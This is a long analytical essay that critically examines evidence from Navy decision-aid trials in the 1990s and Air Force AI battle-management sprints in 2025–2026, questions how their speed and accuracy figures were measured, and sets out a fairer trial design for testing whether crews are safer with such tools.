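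Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why patterns sometimes fail. (This is Susan Hutchins, not the Edwin Hutchins who studied navigation teams.) Officers generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and worry more about one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. A pilot who slows down at low altitude may be trying to get better targeting information, or may have an innocent reason. Officers weigh about a dozen such facts, and two or three rarely settle the judgement. Changes over time are often more informative than any single reading.

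The researchers also ran teams through difficult scenarios using their existing displays. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, or misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first judgement of an aircraft whatever they learned later. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure. The researchers attributed many of these to how much officers had to do.

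In a separate analysis for the programme, *Cognitive Task Analysis and Modeling of Decision Making in Complex Environments*, Zachary, Ryder and Hicinbothom looked at how officers divide their attention. They modelled an expert's knowledge as a set of tasks, each with its own trigger. Several triggers may go off at once, and the tasks then compete for the officer's attention, so he may interrupt one task for a more urgent one and come back to it several times. They wanted a model that was precise enough to drive software and could predict what an officer would do in any scenario, because a description of one scenario would be of little use for designing an aid that had to work in all of them.

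### From the analysis to six modules

The programme's designers turned these findings into a decision aid with six modules, which Hutchins and colleagues describe one by one.

| Module | What it displayed | Strategy or problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Position, course, speed and height of one aircraft, with the aid's own label of threat or non-threat | Slow reading of basic facts |
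| Track history | A graph of the aircraft's movements, with the range of its weapons and the ship's | Matching to a known pattern without having to remember earlier readings |
| Response manager | Bars marking the earliest and latest points at which each planned action would work | Forgotten actions |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a judgement, and the assumptions it requires | Building an explanation, and clinging to a first impression |
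| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares indicating whether each of eight facts fits a threat or a non-threat | Matching to a known pattern |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent aircraft and the next action for each | Overlooked aircraft |

Suppose an aircraft comes towards the ship and the officer suspects an attack. The track history lets him see at a glance whether the aircraft has been descending and whether it is close enough to fire. The basis for assessment might list the aircraft's failure to answer warnings as evidence of a threat, and its use of a civilian air route as evidence against. To accept that it is a threat, he may also have to assume that it carries a weapon. If a friendly fighter is nearby, he can send it to look at the aircraft.

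The designers preferred to show officers the state of the situation instead of telling them what to do. An officer who sees only the word "engage" has to work out the reasons for the advice before he can check whether it is sound. Officers who tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire. The response manager prompted them to act, but it also showed the reason for each prompt, which was where the aircraft was in relation to that action.

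The researchers had seen officers forget actions and overlook aircraft, so they designed two of the modules, the response manager and the priority list, to prevent these mistakes. For the other modules, the analysis identified a strategy, but designers still had to invent a display to support it.

### The test with eight teams

Eight expert teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer, tested the aid in a simulator in San Diego. After training and two practice scenarios, each team fought two scenarios with the aid beside its usual displays and two with the usual displays alone, making 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions close to a coast, in which many aircraft appeared in a short time and some pilots' intentions were hard to read.

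Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the aid 66% of the time. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

To measure awareness, the researchers asked each pair of officers at set times which aircraft mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, officers identified significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through the scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious. The early advantage still matters because a captain who recognises a problem sooner has more ways to deal with it.

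Experts also scored whether each team took the actions that the rules of engagement required. Teams with the aid were significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. Of the results from both projects, this one comes closest to linking an observed problem to a measured improvement, because researchers had seen officers forget defensive actions and designed a module to remind them. But Morrison and colleagues did not have the resources to test the modules separately, so a different module may have caused the improvement.

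The scoring is also open to some doubt. The experts used a modified form of an index of air-defence teamwork. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith later described getting raters to agree on that index as a "major challenge", and redesigned it for the next experiment. The modified form may have worked better, but the result for defensive actions would be more convincing with a figure for how well the experts agreed.

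The aid made no difference to how often teams warned suspicious aircraft or illuminated them with radar, both of which can provoke the other side. The researchers had predicted that better awareness would lead officers to take these steps later. When this didn't happen, they reported that several experts considered these actions a poor measure, since a captain who understands the situation may reasonably decide not to provoke anyone. The experts may be right, but an explanation given after the result supports the aid much less than a successful prediction would have.

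### What changed in the teams' talk

Teams with the aid talked less, which the researchers had expected because officers could read many facts for themselves. The clearest drop was in messages that passed on sensor data. Morrison and colleagues report a t value of 2.16 for this drop from 16 pairs of runs, which gives a moderate effect size of 2.16 / √16 = 0.54.

For critical aircraft and defensive actions, they report only that p was below 0.05. If they used the same kind of test, those effect sizes were at least 0.53, because a smaller effect would not have reached significance with 16 pairs. Each team supplied two of the pairs, so the data provide less evidence than 16 independent pairs would.

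Clarifying talk, in which people repeat, interpret or correct what someone has already said, made up about 20% of messages. Morrison and colleagues report in their abstract that crews sent significantly fewer messages "to clarify the tactical situation" with the aid, but in their detailed results the overall share of clarifying talk did not change. Only questions about an aircraft's speed or height, its radar signals, and how it fitted into the wider picture became less common. Questions about where an aircraft was on the map and what had happened after a warning were as common as before.

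This pattern is more informative than a general fall in questions would have been. The aid displayed speed, height and radar signals, but it had no link to the map and didn't show how pilots had responded to warnings. Officers stopped asking about the displayed information but kept asking about what was missing. This is good evidence that they used the display's content and weren't simply trying harder because they had something new.

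Less talk is not necessarily safer. Navigation teams catch many of their errors because colleagues overhear the numbers. An officer who reads a radar signal silently from his own screen saves time, but his colleagues cannot overhear a misreading. Morrison and colleagues did not report whether teams caught fewer mistakes with the aid. They noticed that officers using it tended to refer to aircraft more precisely, and that teammates seemed readier to query an ambiguous order. These changes could help teams catch more mistakes, although the rise in queries was not statistically significant.

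### No count of wrongful attacks

Morrison and colleagues do not report how many friendly or civilian aircraft the teams attacked, although preventing such attacks was one of the programme's main purposes. They do report that officers rated the basis for assessment highly for helping to avoid these attacks, but the ratings are opinions, and the trial could have counted the attacks.

The omission matters because the measure that improved, defence against imminent threats, concerns the ship's own safety. An aid that makes officers quicker to defend themselves might also make them quicker to fire on an airliner. The evidence against this is indirect. Officers picked out the aircraft that mattered more accurately in the first part of each scenario, and they didn't issue more warnings or illuminate more aircraft. But a team can identify an aircraft as critical and still be wrong about whether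 its pilot means to attack.

### The module that officers disliked

Officers did not like the comparison to normal values or use it as the designers had intended, and the team dropped it from the next version. In theory, it should have been one of the most useful modules, because matching to known patterns was by far the most common strategy in the analysis and the module did that matching for the officers.

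The track history supported the same strategy, and officers rated it highly. Morrison and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the two displays require different kinds of matching. A graph of an aircraft's path lets an officer recognise the whole manoeuvre. The coloured squares split the pattern into eight facts, each compared with fixed ranges, which is awkward when an aircraft at 15,000 feet could belong to either category. Polanyi's example of the batsman who looks at his bat suggests why experts might find it hard to work from separate facts. This explanation is a guess, but the result shows that knowing which strategy experts use isn't enough to decide what to put on the screen.

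The module also had a benefit its designers had not foreseen. An officer could move the cursor over a square to read the details behind it, including any radar signals the ship's sensors had detected from an aircraft. Previously, he had to ask another operator for this information. Morrison and colleagues think this helps explain why officers asked fewer questions about radar signals. When they removed the squares, they kept this kind of data in the track summary.

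Officers' requests also revealed parts of their reasoning that the original analysis had not made clear. Officers wanted the aid joined to the map, because they judge an aircraft partly by what others around it are doing. They also wanted to override the aid's priorities. Morrison and colleagues concluded that officers reason in steps, settling on a provisional answer, such as how urgent an aircraft is, and using it to interpret the next piece of data. Officers can't reason this way if they can't correct the computer's provisional answer. The new version had an integrated map and a small arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

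*A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested the new version against three targets. Users should complete 90% of their tasks, find the aid at least somewhat easy to use, and be at least somewhat satisfied with it. The aid met only the satisfaction target. Everyone enjoyed working with it and thought it would be a significant step forward. As with the AWACS display, users' feelings were a poor guide to their performance.

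### Better understanding or better graphics

The two trials are fairly good evidence that experienced operators can do parts of their job better, in a simulator, with a display based on a study of how they think. They do not show whether the study caused the improvement, because both compared a new design with existing equipment. That equipment made directors look away from the radar or made officers remember an aircraft's earlier height, and almost any competent redesign might have improved on it. The Navy teams also had the aid alongside their usual displays, so part of their gain may have come just from having more information in view.

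The AWACS ratings partly support this worry. Directors thought the circles and the coloured map helped more than the menu and the Nominate button. A good graphic designer might have suggested colouring the water blue without interviewing anyone. The circles support the worry less clearly. Drawing one takes no special knowledge, but choosing which aircraft to circle requires understanding the battle.

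A trial could separate these explanations by adding a third display, designed by another team with the same budget, technology and access to manuals, but without interviews or observation. If crews did equally well with both new displays, the study of their thinking would have added little. Neither project did this. Zachary and colleagues call it "a virtual truism" that design should begin with a detailed account of what operators do, and cite repeated experience that systems designed this way are easier to use. Much of that experience is probably sound, but the programme built on this belief without testing it.

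The same problem arises with displays based on the purposes and limits of the work. Hall (2009) ran a laboratory experiment on a prototype for commanders in tactical operations that followed the principles of ecological interface design. Hall, Shattuck and Bennett (2012), in *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, also compared two command interfaces. But whichever interface does better, comparing two finished products cannot separate the effect of the analysis behind one of them from the effect of its designer's skill.

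In the Navy's last planned experiment, Johnston and colleagues set out to compare eight six-person teams using the ordinary simulator with eight that had both the display and about five and a half hours of extra training in decision-making and teamwork. This is a sensible way to test the whole package, but combining the two makes the cause of any improvement harder to identify, so the Navy would still not know whether to buy the display or just the training. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure. Four teams had completed the experiment by June 1999.

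Morrison, Kelly and colleagues wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998) that significant work remained on how best to design such systems and train people to use them.

The trials provide even less evidence about accidents. In the AWACS battles, one friendly aircraft was lost to friendly fire with each display. One such loss among 17 directors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 29% per battle. A trial of this size would therefore probably have missed even a large increase or decrease in these losses with the new display.

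## The Air Force sprints of 2025 and 2026

Developers in the US Air Force's sprints have about two weeks to build their tools. Unlike most of the displays tested in the 1990s, these tools propose actions, such as using a particular weapon against a target. Most of the public evidence comes from Air Force press releases and interviews with the officers who run the programme. Some of the figures in these sources seem to contradict one another, largely because they measure different things.

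### How a sprint runs

A Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, usually deals with one of the 13 battle management decisions in the Transformational Model. The Shadow Operations Center hosts it in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies and allied crews to take part.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Battle managers first do a baseline run, working through a simulated operation without the new tools while the developers watch. The developers then write their software, and battle managers try it repeatedly in similar scenarios. Finally, crews do the task with the finished tool, and the Air Force compares the results with the baseline.

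Developers can ask the crew questions throughout, including basic ones such as what a codename in the chat log means or what each crew member does. In July 2025 developers often sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute simulations. Some ran the simulation themselves while airmen told them what to do, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. That is a good way to find out which parts of a job are hard. But officials don't mention structured interviews about past incidents, so developers probably learn little about situations that the scenario leaves out.

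A good deal of preparation also came before the two weeks. The Air Force published its *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) fourteen months before the sprint on that subject. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the team behind the sprints, says his staff chose the companies that seemed to understand the problem best and taught them about the Transformational Model.

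Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, the laboratory's director of operations in 2025, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, while his staff go into a sprint expecting to discover something. That is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it is also a reason not to treat the results like those of a formal test.

### April 2025: deciding what to do about an object

Four companies and a team of the laboratory's programmers took part in the first sprint. Their tools had to work out what a crew could and should do about an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. The battle managers were American and Canadian.

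Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that crews with the tools made decisions seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as unaided crews did and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Henley writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff, and the figures come from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team at the time.

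Only the first of these figures measures people using the tools, while the others compare software with people. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools doubled the number of problems humans could address, but Cannon had said only that the software responded to them. The software also produced three times as many solutions as people did, but for more than twice as many problems, so it produced less than one and a half times as many solutions per problem.

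The crews always worked unaided first. By the time they used the tools, they had done a similar scenario and spent days discussing the task with developers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Navy trial of the 1990s varied the order to avoid this problem.

### July 2025: choosing a weapon

In the second sprint, six companies and the laboratory's programmers built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. Making that choice can be slow. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that he rarely needs just one bomb on one aircraft. He may have to find weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link.

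When an order arrived, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said the job took about ten minutes in the baseline run and much less with the tools.

The call for proposals, posted on BidNet Direct, set out what the Air Force wanted to learn about crews working with the software:

- how many opportunities for a decision they recognised or missed
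- how fast they decided
- how accurate their decisions were
- how confident the operator was in the solution
- which technical features the software would need

The published results cover speed, the number of options and, roughly, accuracy. They don't include missed opportunities or operators' confidence, which bear more directly on safety than the number of options does.

### Sixteen times faster or four hundred

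Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations sixteen times faster. A few weeks later, reporters heard a different set of numbers from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team. Crews had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) worked out from this that the software was about 400 times faster:

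crew: 16 × 60 / 3 = 320 seconds per plan

software: 8 / 10 = 0.8 seconds per plan

ratio: 320 / 0.8 = 400

This figure compares the average time per plan. A battle manager with one target would care more about the wait for a usable set of plans, which fell from 960 seconds to eight. By that measure, the software was 120 times faster. The rest of the difference comes from the software producing ten plans instead of three.

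Ohlund gave no times for his figure of sixteen. He may have included the operator's part of the work or averaged over fast and slow tools, but the Air Force hasn't explained which. A 16-minute job done sixteen times faster would take one minute, a plausible time for an operator to read a short list and choose from it. The figure can't be the ratio of the crews' times to the software's reported computing time. The U.S. Department of War reports that recommendations took less than ten seconds, and sixteen times that is under three minutes, much less than the ten or 16 minutes that Claude and Carranza said crews needed.

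The figures for the number of options have a similar problem. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Ohlund said the software produced thirty times as many solutions as people did. If crews produced three per problem, as Claude said, the software would have averaged 90, so the two companies were probably well above average.

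### Subtle errors

Claude also said that not all of the software's plans were completely viable, and that its mistakes were subtle. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

The War Zone calls such errors hallucinations, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the laboratory at the time, told DefenseScoop that some results were wrong because the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables. A person would think of the weather automatically. The brake failure in the airfield example was the same kind of gap. Developers could have found the weather gap by asking any battle manager what rules out an infrared weapon, although the software would still have needed weather data.

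Ohlund described the error rate as similar to people's. He and Claude may both be right, since crews make mistakes too. But Ohlund also said that one company's tool gave valid recommendations only about 70% of the time. He said a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%, but that figure is a projection.

Errors can be harder to catch in one set of plans than in another, even when the error rates are equal. In a list of 300 plans that the crew didn't write, the one with the wrong sensor looks much like the others.

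### Checking three hundred options

The table below shows what different levels of validity would mean for a battle manager who receives 300 options. It is only an illustration, because the Air Force hasn't said whether the tool with 70% validity was one of the two that produced 300 options per problem, and the 97% figure comes from the next sprint, which had a different task.

| Options that are sound | Faulty options in 300 | Chance that the top five include a faulty one | Chance that the chosen plan is faulty |
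|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 83% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 30 | 41% | 2.2% |
| 97% | 9 | 14% | 0.6% |

The third column assumes that faults are independent and that the ranking does nothing to move sound options up the list. The last column assumes that the battle manager reads down the list, catches four out of five faulty options, never rejects a sound one and takes the first that passes. If *f* is the share of faulty options:

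chance that the chosen plan is faulty = 0.2f / (0.2f + 1 − f)

Over a shift of 20 problems, the chance of choosing at least one faulty plan would be about 81% with the 70% tool and 12% with the 97% tool.

Claude wanted a person to check that every plan was viable. That is realistic for ten plans but not for 300, which would take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each, far longer than a crew needs to write its own plan. A battle manager would look at only the first few, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the length of the list. The Air Force hasn't published anything on how often the top-ranked option was sound.

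Faults are also unlikely to be independent. If the software has no data on the cloud, every infrared option is wrong, and the whole top five may fail. A battle manager who notices the cloud can quickly discard all the infrared options, which would be much easier if the tool grouped options by shared assumptions instead of putting them in one long list.

The table also assumes that people check a good tool as carefully as a bad one, which may not be true. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found some evidence that 236 West Point cadets relied on AI more sensibly than similar civilians did, but the cadets were answering survey questions about an imaginary target. But even with no checking, the 97% tool would lead to a faulty plan 3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the 70% tool with careful checking. Fixing the software seems a better use of effort than asking people to catch its mistakes.

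### September 2025: whole courses of action

The third sprint required complete courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Six companies and the laboratory's programmers took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Some problems were standard, such as planning an air strike or finding somewhere for aircraft to land when their base had been damaged. Others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting.

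Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable, meaning they could be carried out and were tactically sound. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Ohlund also said the software was "up to 90% faster", which doesn't quite match, because going from 19 minutes to under a minute is a cut of about 95% or more.

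The comparison was again between software and people. The Air Force intends operators to use the software's plans as a starting point, but it hasn't published how many of the resulting plans were viable. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. A plan can be viable and still lack things an experienced operator would add, so her remark doesn't contradict the 97% figure. But it does suggest that even good plans needed more work, and the "under one minute" figure doesn't include that time.

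### How fair the comparison was

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund openly discusses several reasons for caution.

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% seems to cover people in general. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a tool's quality even when all the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each produce 30 plans, and 80% of each tool's plans are sound in the long run. By luck alone, the top score would average about 90%. Luck of this size can't explain the difference between 48% and 97%, but the 97% is very weak evidence of how well the other six tools did. The Air Force has not published their scores or the best crew's score.

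The Air Force also chose problems outside the operators' normal training. The operators mostly knew air operations, and had one hour to solve problems that also involved space, ships and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the group also included senior people, so the 48% doesn't reflect only beginners' work. But in a real headquarters, the operators could have asked an electronic warfare specialist.

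The operators were used to classified networks with real performance data. For the sprint they had unclassified substitutes and about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. They forgot or misremembered some of this material, while the best tools retained all of it.

But the winning company's developers had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts for the software. This is legitimate work, but the comparison leaves out the time it took, and someone would have to do it again whenever the data changed. If much of the crews' trouble came from remembering 20 pages, a tool as simple as a searchable table of the same clean data might have removed a good part of the gap.

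The organisers deliberately put the crews under pressure, which doesn't affect software. This seems fair, because real crews work under pressure and the tool is partly meant to relieve it.

Weather is a more serious weakness. Finney described it to SIGNAL Media as an important part of the sprint, whereas Ohlund said it was not a primary focus. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay. Closing an airfield tests whether a plan can cope with one fewer airfield, but not whether the software accounts for cloud blocking an infrared sensor. Failing to do so was the kind of mistake Claude had described after the previous sprint, and the 97% is therefore not good evidence that developers had fixed it.

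Without the number of plans, nobody outside the Air Force can tell how precise the 97% is either. If it means 32 plans out of 33, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to almost 100%. The Air Force also hasn't published how the judges decided which plans were viable, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which plans came from software.

The gap is still large enough that the best tool probably produced better plans than these operators on these problems, but that is no reason to expect the same gap in work the operators know well. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

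### May 2026: three tools in a row

The next event combined the decisions from the first three sprints and used a different team's tool for each. An "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools, and operators saw the same screen whichever company's software was running. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the airmen, and developers sat directly behind them.

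In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the tool, they could complete five or six in that time.

This is one team's impression, and a week's practice may also have helped. But it is one of the few figures for people and software working together, and it is close to the sevenfold improvement from April 2025. Both are far below 120 or 400, probably because the software speeds up only part of the job. If five or six taskings fit into about 55 minutes, each takes roughly ten minutes. If the software needs less than one minute of that, as in September, people spend the other nine reading, choosing and passing on decisions. Software that answered instantly would then let the team complete only about a tenth more taskings.

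Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still going on and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The Air Force has published no error rates for the combined tools. Error rates matter more here than in a single sprint because errors carry over from one tool to the next. Three tools that were each right 97% of the time would all be right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent.

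Ohlund is enthusiastic about the "plug-and-play" design because it lets the Air Force replace one company's tool with a better one. This avoids dependence on a single supplier but makes testing harder, since even four tools for each of the three decisions would produce 64 combinations. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and warns that outputs which are valid separately may conflict when combined. The review concerns AI agents that choose their own sources and keep a memory between tasks. Some sprint tools may not work that way, but the warning about combinations still applies to them.

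According to Henley, the event also validated the Transformational Model. The event showed that companies can build compatible tools around the model's divisions, but showing that these are the right divisions would require comparing them with another way of organising the work.

### July 2026: problems without a clear answer

A member of the Space Force led the crew in the most recent sprint. The sprint was probably about a decision called "Posture and Sustain Assets", for which G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) lists a request for proposals from May. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios with changing rules of engagement and, according to Ohlund, ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

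These problems are closer to the one the captain faced with the two F-4s, so they are a better test of what battle managers find hard. They are also harder to score, because judges can agree fairly easily that a fighter lacks the fuel for a route but may reasonably disagree about whether to provoke a pilot whose intentions are unclear. Henley gives no performance figures.

The developers and operators could see measurements of how the process went in both the baseline runs and the runs with the new tools. This should help the developers improve their software quickly. But if they adjust it to raise particular scores in similar scenarios, those scores become a less reliable guide to how the software would perform in different ones.

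The 711th Human Performance Wing, the part of the Air Force Research Laboratory that studies how people work with machines, has gathered data at the sprints. In July 2025 it recorded operators' performance and workload and how people and software worked as a team. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows the Wing's staff analysing workload data on 22 July 2026. Elizabeth Frost, who led the sprint for the research laboratory, said a well-designed combination of people and software can free up operators' mental resources. She may well be right, but the AWACS directors of 1992 felt busier with a display that improved their results, so the workload figures would be worth seeing. The Wing does not appear to have published a technical report on any of the sprints.

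### Trials in Brazil

Other countries' work is hard to compare with the sprints. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that several countries are developing AI planners, but that secrecy makes it hard to judge how advanced they are. Two small Brazilian studies are more open. Both involved military operators and offline AI that answers questions from manuals, but neither tested a tool that proposes courses of action.

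In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three fighter pilots rated three AI models' answers to five tactical questions. The models' average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5. The system's main weakness was that it often needed to find more relevant passages in the manual. The pilots did not use the answers to make decisions, so the ratings are mostly evidence that they liked the tool.

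Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four image analysts and an AI system the same ten-question test on a manual for identifying electronic equipment. Three analysts got every question right and the fourth got eight. The system also got eight and took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. Summarized this way, the result seems similar to the Air Force's.

The complete results are less favorable to the software. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also gave the justifications an analyst would need in order to check its answers, the same model took 20.3 minutes and still scored eight. The fourth analyst had scored eight in 15 minutes. The system ran on a laptop, so faster hardware would help, but the example shows how much a speed figure can depend on whether the software has to justify its answers.

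Dantas and colleagues published every analyst's score and time. They describe the study as a pilot and haven't yet tested analysts working with the system. The Air Force has run that kind of test with many more people but hasn't released comparable data.

### Watching crews or computing quickly

It isn't clear how much observing crews contributed to the sprint results. It probably had little effect on the tools' speed or the number of options they produced, because a program that lists every permitted pairing of weapons and targets will be fast and produce many options even if its developer has never observed a crew. The best tool's success in September seems to have depended heavily on careful preparation of the briefing documents, which a developer could also do without observing crews.

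Operators do report teaching developers useful things. Mohan told DefenseScoop that the crews had helped "teach the vendors to speak the language", so that the tools fitted naturally into their work. He saw improvements between the first demonstration, the first run with data and the final simulations. He also noticed the tools failing to recognise a particular message, the sort of fault a developer sitting beside an operator can correct the same day. In May 2026 Frost saw a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week, and attributed it to the developers' work with operators.

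This is good evidence that feedback helps, but weaker evidence about the value of observing crews before building. Software usually improves between its first and second week, and the operators were also getting used to it. There was also no comparison company that worked from documents alone.

Observing crews would not have revealed some of the most interesting options. The July 2025 scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. The sprint made him consider that something in space might do the job without endangering the aircraft. A tool that copied his habits would have sent the RC-135. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Transformational Model, told DefenseScoop that he wants the software's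 options to counterbalance "human biases", and Mucheberger's case is a good example.

Mucheberger added that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. He would presumably find it hard to tell when the software was wrong to recommend one. The options that add most to what a crew already knows are therefore likely to be the ones it is least able to check. Ohlund's answer is that an Air Force battle manager only prepares choices for a commander and has no authority to order a space or cyber operation. The commander's staff would then need someone who can spot a bad satellite recommendation, comparable to recommending an infrared sensor in cloud.

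The Air Force may already have data that would help show what knowing the work contributes to a tool's performance. The laboratory's own programmers took part in the first four events, and in May 2026 they drew on direct operational experience, while the companies had to learn the job from the crews. Comparing the results of the laboratory's tools with those of the companies' tools would be more informative than another figure for the best tool's performance. The comparison would not isolate the effect of experience, though, because the teams also differed in programming skill and resources.

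## How to test whether a crew is safer with the tool

Most of the Air Force's published figures compare software with people, but whoever approves a tool needs to compare crews with and without it, in situations where a mistake could kill someone. The approver should decide before the first run how to make that comparison and what result would count as a pass, because once the results are in, it is too easy to find some measure on which the tool did well.

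### Counting harm

The trial should report separate counts of attacks on friendly and civilian aircraft, hostile aircraft that get through, and losses on the crew's own side, including aircraft that run out of fuel. A combined score could hide a trade-off between them. Each scenario also needs enough harmless aircraft near the fighting that the crew could realistically attack one by mistake.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) uses measures of this kind. Language models chose targets in 90 simulated crises, and Drinkall counted the civilian targets and scored how much harm to non-combatants the models would accept. One model chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and another chose 0.90. These figures are a poor guide to present tools because the models are now old and no crew took part. A crew trial could still use the same measures.

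Counting harm per decision isn't enough if the tool increases the number of decisions. As an illustration, Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty in a day. At that rate, the system would generate 18,250 a year, over 180 times as many. If a force struck them all, and each strike did only a tenth as much harm to civilians as before, the total harm would still be about 18 times as great. The trial should therefore report harm per mission as well.

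Serious harm will be rare even in a demanding simulation, so the trial should also count events that could lead to it, such as accepting a faulty plan, or preparing to fire on a friendly aircraft and then cancelling.

### Choosing the crews

Crews who helped build the tool shouldn't test it. They know its quirks, they have probably practised on similar scenarios, and they may want it to succeed. It is better to draw crews at random from the units that will use the tool, so that the test includes average and inexperienced operators.

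Testing with real operators matters because people with no stake in a task may not check the tool's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on software that gives reasons for its output. Nine of the studies found automation bias. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks that matched their own work. Three others also used experts on realistic tasks and found only weak evidence of bias. Many of the studies that found bias used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

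This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experts are immune to wrong advice. It also makes most of the detailed experiments on wrong advice hard to apply to a command crew, because they used students.

### A fair baseline

Crews in the baseline run should have everything the tool's users have except the tool, including the same data in the same tidy form, the same time and the same specialists to consult. They also need comparable practice, which directors in the 1992 AWACS trial didn't have. A simple rule is to keep training crews on each arrangement until their scores stop improving.

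Testers can also check whether the recommendations themselves help. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students, who chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Only half the missions came with a recommendation. Separate groups of students saw different amounts of supporting information, which stayed on the screen whether or not there was a recommendation.

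Students chose correctly 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. The recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions, so a student who accepted every one would have done worse than the average student working alone. Students were slightly worse at noticing errors in the system's calculations when it gave a recommendation (93% compared with 94%).

A command trial could test crews with their usual equipment, with the tool's information added, and with the full tool, which also gives recommendations. If crews did as well with the added information as with the full tool, the approver could leave out the recommendations and avoid the risk that crews will accept bad ones.

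### Balancing the order

Half the crews should start with the tool, so that practice doesn't favour either condition, as it may have done in the Air Force sprints. The approver also needs two scenarios of similar difficulty, since a crew that repeats a scenario will remember it. With 20 crews, the schedule might look like this:

| Crews | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Scenario A with the tool | Scenario B without it |
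| 6–10 | Scenario A without the tool | Scenario B with it |
| 11–15 | Scenario B with the tool | Scenario A without it |
| 16–20 | Scenario B without the tool | Scenario A with it |

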